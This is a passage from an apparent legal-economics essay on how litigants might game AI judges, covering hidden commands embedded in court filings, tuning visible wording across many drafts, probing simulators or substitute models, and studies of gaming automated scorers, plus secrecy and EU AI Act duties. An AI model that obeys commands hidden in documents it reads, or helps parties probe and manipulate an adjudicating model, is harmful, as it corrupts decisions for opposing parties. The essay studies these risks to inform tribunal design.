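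25,300(1 − *d*) > 84,250*d*,

which holds when *d* is below about 23%. If the command adds only 2 points to the chance of success, the threshold falls to about 6%. Even moderately good screening could therefore make the fine a deterrent, and the prospect of suspension from practice makes the gamble worse for a lawyer. A litigant without a lawyer has no licence to lose, and a return to paper filing costs him little. Elliott carried on hiding text after an explicit warning, although he may not be typical.

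### What remains in plain sight

Screening and sanctions may therefore work reasonably well against hidden commands, but both depend on something being concealed. The homeowner who tried forty drafts and filed the one that called the tiler's message "informal" hid nothing in her filing. The visible page and the underlying file contain the same words, so a screen has nothing to flag. Her statement is true, and the tiler can read it and reply. Her filing also meets Spader's standard, because the reader sees what she wrote.

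The ex parte comparison also fails here. A secret letter to a judge is unfair because the opponent cannot answer it, whereas the tiler can answer the word "informal" but has no reason to think it needs an answer. Spader remarks that Elliott could have addressed an AI in visible words. An open request for any AI reader to favour the claimant would at least let the opponent object, but a poorly designed model might still obey it. Telling the model to treat filings only as material for analysis, as Sagin suggests for lawyers' own tools, should help with both hidden and visible commands.

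An operator can reasonably tell a judge model never to take orders from a filing, but that would not do much about phrasing. The model has to weigh the parties' arguments, so it cannot be told never to be influenced by them. A model that gives too much weight to a certain word can still be following its instructions. Stricter enforcement against hidden text could even shift effort toward phrasing, because a party that wants an unfair advantage can avoid the fine by paying for dozens more drafts to find wording the model favors.

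## How people adapt to automated scorers and to human judges

Few AI judges decide real disputes yet, so we have little field evidence on whether litigants adjust their visible wording to suit them. Companies, borrowers and students have dealt with automated readers for longer. Lawyers have adapted to human judges for even longer, so an AI judge that is easy to game could still be no worse than the person it replaces.

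### Companies and the 2011 word list

Investment firms use software to read US companies' annual and quarterly reports, and they trade on what it finds. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied whether companies write their reports differently when they expect software to read them. Their working paper, revised in April 2022, gives the method and figures.

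The US Securities and Exchange Commission logged downloads from its public database of company reports. Cao and colleagues counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in one day, and they also included traffic that the log attributed to web crawlers. On this measure, machines made 39% of downloads in 2003 and 78% in 2016. Cao and colleagues estimated each new report's likely machine readership from downloads of the company's reports over roughly the previous year. A download doesn't prove that a program analysed the text, but the heaviest downloaders included hedge funds known for automated trading, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma.

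Some of this adaptation was harmless. Companies with more machine readers produced reports that software could parse more easily, for example with properly labelled tables. The number of downloads by people was not associated with how easily software could parse the reports.

Their main test concerns tone. Researchers had long measured the tone of financial writing with a general-purpose Harvard dictionary, which counts words such as "liability" as negative. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in finance, and software that scores company reports came to use it as a standard tool. The publication created a natural experiment, a change that affected some companies and not others without a researcher arranging it. If companies were writing for machines, those with many machine readers should have started to avoid the new list's words after 2011,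 but not the Harvard words, which they had no new reason to avoid.

Until 2011, the use of the new list's words relative to the Harvard words moved roughly in parallel in the reports of companies with high and low machine readership. After 2011, a company whose machine readership was one standard deviation higher used 9 to 11 fewer of the new list's words per 10,000, beyond any earlier difference. That is around 6% of the average report's 163 per 10,000. Use of the Harvard words did not fall similarly.

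A drop of about ten words in 10,000 is small, and Cao and colleagues measured only the companies' wording, so they don't show whether the change led the software to misjudge any company. Heavily downloaded companies also tend to be larger, so something else about them may have changed after 2011. The comparison with Harvard words makes this less likely but can't rule it out. The 2011 cutoff is also slightly imprecise, because Loughran and McDonald had circulated their paper online since 2009.

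Cao and colleagues also list the words whose use fell most, including "restatement", "misstatement", "declined" and "restructuring". Some of these appeared 10–35% less often per report. This is weaker evidence of adaptation because it only compares 2004–2010 with 2012–2016, and the earlier period includes the financial crisis, when companies had more restructuring to report.

The published version adds a second event, the 2018 release of BERT, a language model that takes a word's context into account. It also finds a stronger effect among companies that had more to gain from a good tone, such as those in need of outside finance, and among those that risked less by managing it, such as those less likely to be sued. The risk of a lawsuit gives a company's readers some of the protection that an opposing party gives a judge.

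### Phone users in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya and elsewhere offer small loans through phone apps and set credit limits based partly on how applicants use their phones. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had studied one such lender for several months with 30 SIM cards, worked out its rule and taken $30,000 in a day. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) built an app that imitates these loan apps and ran a field experiment with 1,557 people in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid weekly rewards instead.

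The researchers first learned how easily people could change each habit. The app might offer a participant 12 Kenyan shillings, or about 12 US cents, for every incoming call in a given week. Participants could easily send more texts, but they found it harder to receive more calls, and harder still to change habits such as their average call length. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change a habit as someone at the 10th.

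Next, the researchers offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to participants whose phone use led the app to classify them as, for example, high earners. They compared an ordinary formula, which used whichever habits best predicted a characteristic when nobody had a reason to change them, with a resistant one, which allowed for the changes that its rewards would cause. To predict income, the ordinary formula added money for outgoing calls and incoming texts and deducted it for outgoing texts. The resistant formula cut the deduction for outgoing texts by almost three-quarters, dropped incoming texts and made a small deduction for evening texts, which were somewhat harder to manipulate.

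Some participants learned only what the app was trying to detect. Others saw the formula itself, in a form such as "plus 5 Ksh. for every 10 calls you make", an example from the experiment's 2026 online appendix, along with a calculator for working out their earnings. The table gives the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their real characteristics, averaged over all the characteristics tested. (The measure is root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses.)

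| Condition | Ordinary formula | Resistant formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reward for changing habits | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary formula raised its error by 23%. Switching from the secret ordinary formula to the disclosed resistant one raised the error by only 9.3%. (*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reported about 8%.) The 51-cent difference between the two disclosed formulas was statistically significant across all the characteristics together, but the difference for income alone was not.

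The first row shows that the ordinary formula was slightly but significantly more accurate before anyone had a reason to change their habits. A developer who compared the two on old data would have chosen it, but it did worse once participants knew the formula. Past-case tests of AI judges could mislead a tribunal in the same way if one model scores higher because it relies on proxies that parties can easily change.

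Participants who saw only the target, and not the formula, were bad at gaming. Across all the formulas, only 38.5% of their estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4% among participants who had seen the formula. But those who hadn't seen it had little chance to practise, and a litigant who can probe a model may learn what works without seeing a formula.

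Björkegren and colleagues also tried to predict each formula's error once people could game it. Their behavioural model implied that the ordinary formula's error would reach $7.78 after disclosure, far above the actual $4.64. Its prediction for the resistant formula, $4.02, was close to the observed $4.13. So people gamed the ordinary formula much less effectively than the model implied, which is a reason for caution about worked examples in which every claimant responds perfectly. The app's predictions were also weak before any gaming, since phone habits explained only about 3% of the variation in income. Gaming may reduce the accuracy of such a weak rule less than that of a good one.

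To build an AI judge that resists gaming, a tribunal would need to know which features of a case parties can easily change. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to different rewards for changing their phone habits. The difficulty of changing each habit, as implied by these predictions, correlated only 0.30 with the difficulty measured in an experiment that paid phone users to change. The predictions were still accurate enough to improve the simulated performance of one of two formulas, but a tribunal that relied on intuition would probably misjudge many features. Paying randomly chosen litigants to alter their filings would hardly be acceptable in live cases, but a tribunal could run a similar experiment with volunteers and invented disputes.

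Many developers instead retrain a model on new data once people have started gaming it. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, about four rounds of retraining brought an ordinary formula close to the resistant one, but further rounds made it worse. Each new formula corrected for the tricks that worked on the last one but made other tricks effective. An operator who periodically retrains an AI judge on recent filings could face the same problem.

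### Fooling an essay scorer

Around 2000, Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE) for graduate school applicants, invited writing specialists to try to fool e-rater, the program it had developed to score essays. One entry repeated a few paragraphs 37 times and earned a high score. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) concluded in *Stumping E-Rater* that the program could give inaccurate scores if an examiner used it alone in an important test. Powers and colleagues (2014) report that later versions flag such essays as a result of the research.

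The flags did not remove the underlying weakness. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a program that Perelman and three undergraduates wrote in 2014 in four weekly meetings. It turns up to three keywords into grammatical-looking nonsense full of long, rare words, which e-rater treated as a sign of good vocabulary. Perelman paid to submit 38 of these essays to a practice website for the GRE. On a scale from 1 to 6, all scored at least 4, and 16 scored 6. Length helped, since 14 of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words.

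ETS researchers then built a tool to flag essays generated by Perelman's program. Perelman, a long-standing critic of automated scoring, replies that no student could have used his program in an exam, but that students can memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs. He also points out that the newer version of e-rater still gave the flagged essays middling to high scores, mostly 3s and 4s on two tasks and almost all 5s on another.

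Nonsense essays show what the scorer overlooks but don't measure how much real students gain. A 2014 ETS study replaced 5% of the words in essays with longer, rarer ones and found that scores rose only modestly. Perelman objects that this is just ten words in a 200-word essay.

A comparison of e-rater with human raters provides better evidence about real candidates. On one GRE essay task, e-rater scored candidates from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than people did. The ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might be part of the reason. Candidates memorised long passages of well-written text, which human raters may have recognised as somewhat off topic and marked down. Perelman adds that e-rater misses more than half of the errors in the use of "a" and "the", which may also contribute to the gap. The gap therefore can't be attributed entirely to gaming, and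 nobody has shown how much of it coaching explains.

A language model should detect that Perelman's essays are nonsense, but it probably has subtler weaknesses. The practice website is a closer parallel to AI judging. Anyone who paid could use it to find out privately what the real scorer rewarded, and the American Arbitration Association's simulator lets a party do the same with the association's AI arbitrator.

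### What lawyers do for their clients

Human judges also respond to who is arguing. James Anderson and Paul Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, compared lawyers in Philadelphia murder cases, where the way lawyers were assigned came close to an experiment. The city assigned about one in five poor defendants to its public defenders and the rest to court-appointed private lawyers. The public defenders' clients were 19% less likely to be convicted of murder and 62% less likely to get a life sentence, and their expected time in prison was 24% shorter.

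The effect of legal help varies across civil cases. In *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, James Greiner, Cassandra Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy (2013) ran a randomised trial with tenants facing eviction in Massachusetts. About two-thirds of those offered a lawyer for the whole case kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those offered only limited help. But in an earlier study of appeals over unemployment benefits, *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) found that an offer of representation from law students had no clear effect on whether claimants won. Those hearings are fairly informal and the judge asks many of the questions, so claimants may have needed less help.

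None of these differences measures gaming, because a lawyer may help the court reach the right result by finding a witness, meeting a deadline or noticing that a landlord served the wrong notice. Anderson and Heaton attributed much of the gap in Philadelphia to preparation, since appointed lawyers who were poorly paid and worked in isolation prepared less. The trials also changed the overall quality of representation, so they can't isolate the effect of knowing a particular judge's habits.

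Human courts are an imperfect benchmark for AI judges. The offer of a full-service lawyer roughly doubled a tenant's chance of keeping her home, so the results for tenants with only limited help cannot all have reflected the merits of their cases. An AI judge might narrow that gap if it asked the questions a good lawyer would have raised, but it might widen the gap if only represented tenants could afford to test how it responds.

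### Choosing the judge

Lawyers who know a judge's habits can often gain more by choosing where to file than by changing what they write. Jonas Anderson and Paul Gugliuzza describe an extreme example in *Federal Judge Seeks Patent Cases* (2021). The federal court in Waco, Texas, received five patent cases in 2016 and 2017 combined. In 2018 Alan Albright became its only judge and began encouraging patent owners to file there. In 2020 they filed nearly 800 cases, more than a fifth of all patent suits in the country. Anyone who filed in Waco knew Albright would hear the case, which they could not have known if cases were randomly assigned among many judges.

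Defendants also try to move cases. Kevin Clermont and Theodore Eisenberg (1995), in *Exorcising the Evil of Forum-Shopping*, found that plaintiffs won 58% of judgments in US federal civil cases overall, but only 37% in cases that defendants had moved there from state courts. Part of this gap must reflect differences between the cases, since defendants choose which ones to move, but the gap is still consistent with lawyers' belief that the choice of court matters.

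If a tribunal used the same AI judge for every case, parties would have no reason to shop among its judges. They could still choose between that tribunal and another, or refuse an optional AI judge whenever a simulator predicted a loss. A company that did so would improve its results without changing its filings.

Several firms sell information that helps lawyers make these choices. Lex Machina, which LexisNexis owns, reports how often a judge grants particular motions and how long cases take. LexisNexis's Context finds the decisions and passages that a judge tends to cite, which a lawyer can put in a brief. Pre/Dicta forecasts how a US federal judge will rule on a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case early. The company claims its forecasts are about 85% accurate and says it bases them on the judge's background and record rather than the arguments in the briefs.

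That figure comes from a company selling the product, and it means little without a baseline. If the judges in the sample had denied 70% of the motions, always predicting denial would have been 70% accurate. Even an accurate forecast of this kind helps a lawyer mainly with deciding whether to settle or file elsewhere. It helps little with drafting, because she can't change the judge's background. Context is closer to a guide for writing to a particular judge, but a judge's past opinions show only the reasons she was willing to give. A party who tests drafts on a model also learns what affects its decisions but doesn't appear in its stated reasons.

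France has restricted this market. Article 33 of its justice reform law of 23 March 2019 forbids reusing the identity of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. Researchers and companies may still study published decisions without profiling individual judges, for example to estimate the usual compensation for an injury. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiling could lead people to put pressure on judges or to choose courts strategically.

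The ban protects people, and its wording does not seem to cover profiles of AI models. Of the Council's two concerns, intimidation does not apply to a model, but parties can still steer cases towards or away from one. The public also has a stronger interest in the study of a model that decides thousands of cases, because researchers who couldn't test it would struggle to find its mistakes. A rule against all profiling of AI judges would stop those researchers as well as litigants.

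### Are human judges harder to game?

The evidence doesn't show that parties influence human judges less overall than they influence automated scorers. The effects of lawyers and forum choice look larger than the companies' shift of ten words in 10,000, but the studies measure things too different to rank on one scale. Human judges and automated scorers differ mostly in what a party has to do to get an advantage.

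**Time and money.** Perelman's team needed four short meetings and the fee for a practice site. Companies could look up the financial word list for free. Lawyers who want to influence a human judge usually have to spend time preparing each case, and much of that time goes into evidence and law that the judge ought to hear about anyway. When influencing a judge takes a lot of work, and most of that work is useful, less of the influence is gaming. Reverse-engineering a secret rule can still take months, as it did for the fraudster with 30 SIM cards, though he had to generate phone records and a litigant only has to generate text.

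People sometimes adapt to a human judge faster than to a machine. Patent owners were filing in Waco in large numbers within about two years of Albright's appointment, while the gap between companies with high and low machine readership opened over several years. News of a friendly judge travels through a small, well-connected profession. But a lawyer who wants to know how a human judge will react to a new argument has to file it in a real case and may wait months for a ruling, while a party with access to a copy of an AI judge could get an answer in minutes.

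Experiments on a model are also hard for an opponent to detect. Cao and colleagues cite anecdotal accounts of companies' investor relations departments running draft reports through algorithms before publishing them. Readers can't tell from the final report how many drafts came before it. The researchers could detect the resulting change in wording only because they had hundreds of thousands of reports to compare. A party answering one tuned filing would not have a comparable set of filings.

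A trick that works on one human judge usually affects few cases, because she hears only a small share of them. Litigants created an exception in Waco by bringing their cases to one judge, but an operator that uses a single model concentrates cases this way from the start. The financial word list had a wider effect because many investors' programs used it, so a company could adapt to all of them at once. If several tribunals licensed the same AI judge, litigants could likewise adapt to all of them at once.

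Human readers' clearest advantage is in noticing patterns across essays. Perelman recounts that readers of placement essays at Brooklyn College came across a batch that used the connecting words "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, and immediately recognised coaching. ETS, by contrast, had to build a separate flag for each trick it knew about. A model that reads each case with no memory of the others would miss such a pattern. Its operator could add software that compares filings across cases, which would spot repeated phrases better than a person would. But the software would find little if each party used a model to reword the trick.

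People are much worse at noticing influences on themselves. The judges in the war crimes experiment responded strongly to whether the defendant was sympathetic, though the law gave them no reason to. Lawyers have known about this tendency for centuries, so they can exploit it without any probing. No operator can retrain the judges, whereas someone can at least run thousands of paired cases through a model, measure the effect of a phrase or a tone, and try to reduce it before the next case.

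A human judge seems harder to experiment on than an AI judge and more likely to notice a repeated trick, but is not clearly harder to influence. If only large companies can afford to probe the model, they could gain an advantage like the one better lawyers give them now, at a much lower price per case.

### What an opponent would change

Of the three, company reports are the most like court filings, because skilled writers choose true words with a reader in mind. But a company's rival can't file a reply to its annual report, point out that the word "restatement" is missing and attach the earlier accounts. In court, the other side can reply and has a strong reason to supply whatever a filing leaves out. Omitting bad news should therefore work less well on an AI judge than on an investor's program, if the opponent knows the news.

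Changing how one uses a phone is more like changing one's conduct before a dispute than like arguing in court. Participants in Kenya actually made more calls or sent fewer texts, much as a tiler might get his customers to sign certificates of satisfaction. An opponent can challenge what a certificate proves, but if every tiler collects them, she may have no contrary document, and the judge will have only the tiler's records. Replying in court therefore does little to counter evidence that one side shaped months earlier.

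Student essays face no opponent and mostly contain no facts that anyone could check. A student can invent a supporting example without e-rater detecting it, but a litigant who does so risks a sanction and an embarrassing cross-examination. The essay evidence therefore probably overstates how well empty but impressive writing would work in a contested case. It is more relevant to padding and style, which an opponent can't refute because they assert nothing.

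All three scorers were also far simpler than a language model. They counted words or added up a few weighted features, and in two cases people could read the formula. A party adapting to an AI judge would have to discover what it rewards, which might change with the facts of the case, so the results from Kenya are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in litigation.

These findings apply best to undefended cases, such as debt-collection claims that nobody answers. If an AI judge checked those claims, a creditor that filed thousands of them would be in much the same position as a company writing for software that investors use, except that the company, unlike the creditor, has to worry about being sued.

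## Whether keeping the model secret would help

In the Kenyan experiment, people who knew only what the app was trying to detect mostly changed the wrong habits. That suggests a tribunal could prevent a lot of gaming by keeping its AI judge secret, but much depends on what it hides.

### Three meanings of opacity

People call a model opaque when nobody can interpret it, when its operator withholds the details, or when outsiders can't query it. A model can have any one of these properties without the others. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and even its developers usually can't reduce a decision to a readable rule. But a lender's secret formula might have only five terms, and anyone who saw it could understand it.

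Making a model hard to interpret does little to stop litigants from probing it. Suppose that nobody can interpret the model in the tile dispute, but anyone may run it. The homeowner submits her statement 50 times and wins 24 times. She then adds that she has lived in the house for twenty years, which has no bearing on the adhesive, and wins 36 times out of 50. She can use the added sentence without knowing why it works.

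Keeping a model's details secret adds little protection against gaming if parties can still query it. The American Arbitration Association, for example, withholds its AI arbitrator's draft awards but offers parties a simulator. A tribunal could instead publish its prompt and criteria but refuse all queries. That would probably make gaming harder, because parties would know the stated criteria but couldn't easily find out what else affects the model's decisions.

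### The case for secrecy

Even imperfect secrecy can be useful. A party who can't tell what the model rewards may have no better plan than to write the filing that a good judge would want. If someone finds a trick by chance, she can't easily confirm that it works, so it may not spread.

*Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, describes how revealing the way a public body's software works can help people manipulate it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has a tool that reads disclosure forms to find investment brokers who deserve closer scrutiny. A firm that knew how the tool worked could add or omit key phrases to avoid that scrutiny. Patent applicants have long adjusted their applications to reach examining units that grant more patents. If software sorts the applications, they might do the same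 by adding random noise to an image. A person would ignore the noise, but it can make a model misclassify the image.

Engstrom and colleagues suggest that publishing technical details may suit a system that allocates welfare benefits but could ruin one that selects targets for enforcement. An AI judge has something in common with both, because a litigant has a strong claim to know why she lost, like a benefits claimant, but also has a reason to exploit whatever she learns, as a regulated firm does.

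Their report also shows how secrets can get out. The company that supplied the US Patent and Trademark Office with its classification tool also sells services to patent applicants and advertises its work for the office. Building a tool in-house reduces this risk. They also list technical defences, such as training a model against an adversary that tries to fool it, but warn that these can make a model harder to interpret. They conclude that agencies must sometimes tolerate gaming for the sake of openness, and sometimes shouldn't build the algorithm at all.

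Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy can fail even if nobody leaks the rule, because outsiders can often infer it from its results. But they accept that some rules may perform well only if they stay hidden.

### Guessing where the bar is

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) extends the game between Jury and Contestant to the case where Jury keeps its rule secret. Contestant sees a sample of other people's features and the verdict each person received, such as her friends' loan applications and whether the bank approved them. She uses the sample to estimate the rule, then changes her own features to satisfy the estimate. In Germany, volunteers similarly pooled their data to try to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, the country's secret credit score.

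If *f* is the real rule and *f̂* is Contestant's estimate, the price of opacity is

err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*).

This is the rule's error rate when people respond to their estimate of it, minus its error rate when they respond to the published rule. A positive difference means secrecy made the decisions less accurate.

When the tribunal that scores claims from 0 to 100 published a bar of 80, only the sound claims, which start at 60 or above, could reach it. If the tribunal instead hides the bar and claimants wrongly infer from past results that it is 75, sound claimants who start below 75 raise their scores only to 75 and lose. Those who start between 75 and 80 also lose, because they think their scores are already high enough and don't raise them. Although only 50 of the 1,000 claimants start between the guess and the real bar, 200 lose cases they deserved to win, because claimants stop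 where they believe the bar to be.

Secrecy has a different effect if the tribunal made no allowance for gaming and set its bar at 60:

| What claimants believe | Accuracy with a bar of 80 | Accuracy with a bar of 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The true bar, because the tribunal published it | 100% | 80% |
| A bar 5 points too low | 80% | 100% |
| A bar 5 points too high | 95% | 85% |

If claimants with unsound cases think a secret bar of 60 is 55, they raise their scores just enough to clear 55 and lose, as they should. They would have cleared 60 if the bar had been published. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that the "price of opacity" can be negative, meaning that secrecy can reduce errors, and that a secret rule with no allowance for gaming can even beat the best published rule. Their main results concern an "optimistic firm", which adopts a gaming-resistant rule and then hides it. A tribunal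 that buys an ordinary language model probably hasn't allowed for gaming, so their warning about secrecy applies to it less directly.

They also prove a condition under which secrecy must reduce accuracy. In their model, everyone whose result is changed by secrecy goes from acceptance to rejection. Suppose that a published rule is wrong about 5% of people and that hiding it changes the results of 12%. At most 5 of those 12 percentage points can be corrections, because the published rule made no other mistakes. At least 7 points must be new mistakes, so the error rate rises by at least 2 points. More generally, secrecy raises the error rate whenever it changes more than twice as many results as the published rule gets wrong. In a lawsuit, each new rejection would be a win for the defendant.

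### Loan applicants in the dark

Ghalme and colleagues tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a US website where people lend to one another. They used six features that applicants could change, such as how much of their card limit they had used. They applied Hardt and colleagues' gaming-resistant method and simulated how applicants would respond.

When applicants knew the rule, it was about as accurate as an ordinary method was on data that nobody had gamed (84%). Its accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower when applicants had to learn the rule from a few examples, and still about 4 points lower when they had 4,096 examples each. Even with 1,024 examples, applicants often changed the right things but not by enough to meet the rule's threshold.

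When applicants had few examples to learn from, the secret rule refused roughly half of the creditworthy people whom the published rule would have approved. Prosper once had a social network, so the researchers could also simulate what each user would learn from friends and friends of friends. In the simulation, one user would have been approved if she had left her details alone. But the site had turned down nearly everyone whose result she could see, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and was refused.

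The experiment used real applications but simulated behaviour, and it measured accuracy against Prosper's own risk grades, not whether people repaid. The simulated applicants aimed to clear the estimated bar with as little effort as possible. When the researchers let them make a little extra effort to be safe, the gap shrank, though closing it took about 1,000 examples and a safety margin equal to 10% of the total effort allowed. A litigant who can easily improve her filing would probably aim well above the bar, which would make secrecy less harmful to sound claimants but also less effective against unsound ones.

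Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a decision-maker who keeps changing the rule. People can't see the current version, so they respond to a weighted average of earlier ones, with older versions counting for less. In some settings, hiding the current rule multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how slowly people's memory of old rules fades. If γ is 0.9, the worst case is ten times as bad, though the average case isn't necessarily. The result also requires a rule that changes. If the model is fixed, people who have learned the rule from old decisions already know the current one.

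### When disclosure improves what people do

All these calculations treat adaptation as a distortion. In *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) model a case where some adaptation can be valuable. A firm wants to hire talented applicants but can't observe talent. It looks at education, which makes people more productive and which talented applicants can acquire more easily. It also uses a proxy that correlates with talent but doesn't raise productivity. While the algorithm is secret, applicants know that education matters but can't identify the proxy. Once the firm discloses the algorithm, everyone acquires the proxy with almost no effort.

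Suppose that a job is worth 100 to an applicant, and that education costs talented applicants 40 and others 120. 80% of talented applicants and 20% of the others have the proxy. Under secrecy, the firm hires anyone with either the proxy or an education. A talented applicant already has an 80% chance of a job, so education would gain her only 20, and she doesn't pay 40 for it. After disclosure, everyone has the proxy, so the firm stops relying on it. Education is now worth 100, so only talented applicants pay for it, and the firm hires all of them and nobody else.

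Wang and colleagues find two main situations in which disclosure helps the firm:

- Talented people can acquire the valuable feature much more cheaply than others, as in the example, so disclosure separates the two groups.
- The cost is moderate for both groups, so both acquire the feature, and it raises productivity enough to make up for the lost proxy.

Disclosure never helps the firm if it doesn't change how much people invest in the valuable feature. If education is too expensive for anyone, for instance, the firm loses a useful proxy without getting more educated applicants. Applicants and the firm often prefer opposite policies. In the example, a talented applicant's expected gain falls from 80 to 60 after disclosure because she now has to pay for an education.

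The tiler's damp readings resemble education, and his certificates of satisfaction resemble the proxy. If every tiler knew that the model favoured certificates, every tiler would collect them. Careful tilers would then have to test their floors to stand out, and many floors would improve. But this only works if the operator stops the model from rewarding certificates once everyone has them. If the model stayed fixed, disclosure would spread the trick without improving the floors. The result also assumes that the alternative to disclosure is a secret people can't crack. If tilers can discover the proxy by probing, secrecy protects the tribunal much less than it protects the firm in the paper's model.

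Selective disclosure follows fairly naturally from Cofone and Strandburg's tests for a harmful proxy. A tribunal could publicise the evidence it wants parties to collect, and keep secret any bias the model has towards certain phrases while trying to remove that bias.

A tribunal could also disclose several possible rules without saying which one it will use. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies a decision-maker who publishes a set of rules that must include the real one. For instance, an employer might say that an interview will cover either problem-solving or algorithms, so that candidates have to prepare for both. On artificial data built to illustrate the idea, a single published rule designed to account for gaming was 88.4% accurate. Accuracy rose to 94.5% with one decoy rule and 99.2% with two.

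The gain depends on people changing their features only if they are sure to succeed under every rule in the set. That is plausible when the change takes months of studying. But a litigant who can redraft a filing in seconds would be more likely to gamble on one rule, or to write something that does reasonably well under all of them.

### Substitute models

A party who can't query the AI judge may still be able to build a substitute model that imitates it. If a tribunal publishes its decisions and the filings are also available, a law firm could train a model on thousands of filings paired with the resulting decisions, then test its drafts on that model. The substitute would be useful even if it didn't predict every result, as long as it shared enough of the judge model's weaknesses that a draft which did better on one usually did better on the other.

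Gaps in the published record would make it harder for litigants to infer a secret model's behavior from its past decisions. Many tribunals publish the decision but not the filings, and private arbitrations often publish neither. The published cases also leave out disputes that settled. And if parties have never used a certain phrase, past decisions can't show how the model would respond to it.

If the AI judge is a commercial model with a private prompt, a party can often copy most of the system by buying access to the same model and writing a plausible prompt, without seeing the tribunal's version. A different commercial model may also help somewhat, since the models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested usually agreed on the winner. But that agreement doesn't show that a phrase tuned on one model will work on another. A researcher could test this by tuning filings on a model with one prompt,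 then submitting them to the same model with another prompt and to a rival model.

To prevent copying of this kind, a tribunal would have to use a model that nobody else can run. It could train its own, or pay a company to adapt one and keep the adapted version private. Hiding only the prompt or the supplier's name would be cheaper but much less secure, because a party can try the few leading models and see which best matches the published decisions.

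### Why frequent litigants learn faster

A company with enough cases can experiment on a private model even without a simulator, because the model still has to decide those cases. Suppose a debt collector thinks that adding a certain sentence to its filings raises its chance of winning a contested claim from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size by the usual statistical standard, it would need about 390 claims with the sentence and 390 without. A company that files 5,000 similar claims a year could finish the experiment in about eight weeks, but a homeowner with one dispute could not run it.

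If anyone could query the model, the homeowner could run the same comparison in an afternoon. Secrecy may therefore reduce gaming overall but give a larger advantage to the parties who still manage it, because their opponents can't copy, object to or report a tactic they don't know about.

Engstrom and colleagues raise a similar concern about enforcement. Large firms can employ computer scientists to reverse-engineer an agency's model and avoid its attention, so enforcement may fall more heavily on small firms. They warn that political support for government AI could collapse if people see it as rigged. In the Prosper simulation, well-connected users also saw more decisions and estimated the rule better. Lawyers who represent many individuals could narrow the gap by pooling what they learn, much as the SCHUFA volunteers did. A tenants' association, for example, could collect its members'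 filings and results.

### How much the law allows a tribunal to hide

Engstrom and colleagues note that US officials who deny benefits or make decisions that affect people's rights generally have to explain why. Courts in many countries also have to give reasons. These duties limit secrecy, but they mostly reveal the grounds on which parties ought to compete and leave the undesirable proxies hidden. Future claimants might learn from a decision that the homeowner lost because she switched on the heating too early, and so know to keep a record of the date. They would not learn that the tiler's confident tone also counted in his favour.

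US courts have ruled on undisclosed algorithms in some cases, though none of these involved an AI judge. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing even though the company that produced it kept its method secret. Eric Loomis could check the information that went into his score but not how the company weighed it. The court held that this did not violate due process, provided that the score did not determine the sentence and that judges received a written warning about its limits. It would be hard for an AI judge to meet the first condition, because its output determines the result, or nearly determines it.

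In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court let teachers pursue a due process claim over the use of secret performance scores that could lead to their dismissal. The teachers had no meaningful way to check the scores for mistakes. The judge reasoned that the company that produced the scores could keep its trade secrets, but the school district might then have to stop using the scores for decisions about teachers' jobs. A public tribunal might likewise have to choose between keeping its model secret and using it to decide cases. Private arbitration rests mainly on consent, so constitutional due process limits it much less.

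The EU's Court of Justice distinguished explaining a decision from disclosing the algorithm in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a data protection case about a woman who could not get a phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, and the company did not necessarily have to disclose it. If the company claimed a trade secret, a court or regulator would weigh that claim against her rights.

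The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they help judicial authorities interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It treats similar systems in alternative dispute resolution the same way. Three of its duties bear on secrecy:

- Under Article 13, the provider must give the court enough information to interpret the system's output and use it properly, including information about accuracy and foreseeable risks. It does not have to publish the model or give these instructions to litigants.
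- Under Article 15, the system must be suitably accurate and resilient. Where appropriate, this includes protection against inputs that someone has designed to make the model err. A hidden command seems to be covered, but it is less clear that a truthful filing would be, even if its author tested forty drafts.
- Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system in decisions about people must tell them so.

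These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes courts and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision. None of this requires a court to let litigants query its model, so European courts will still be able to restrict access.

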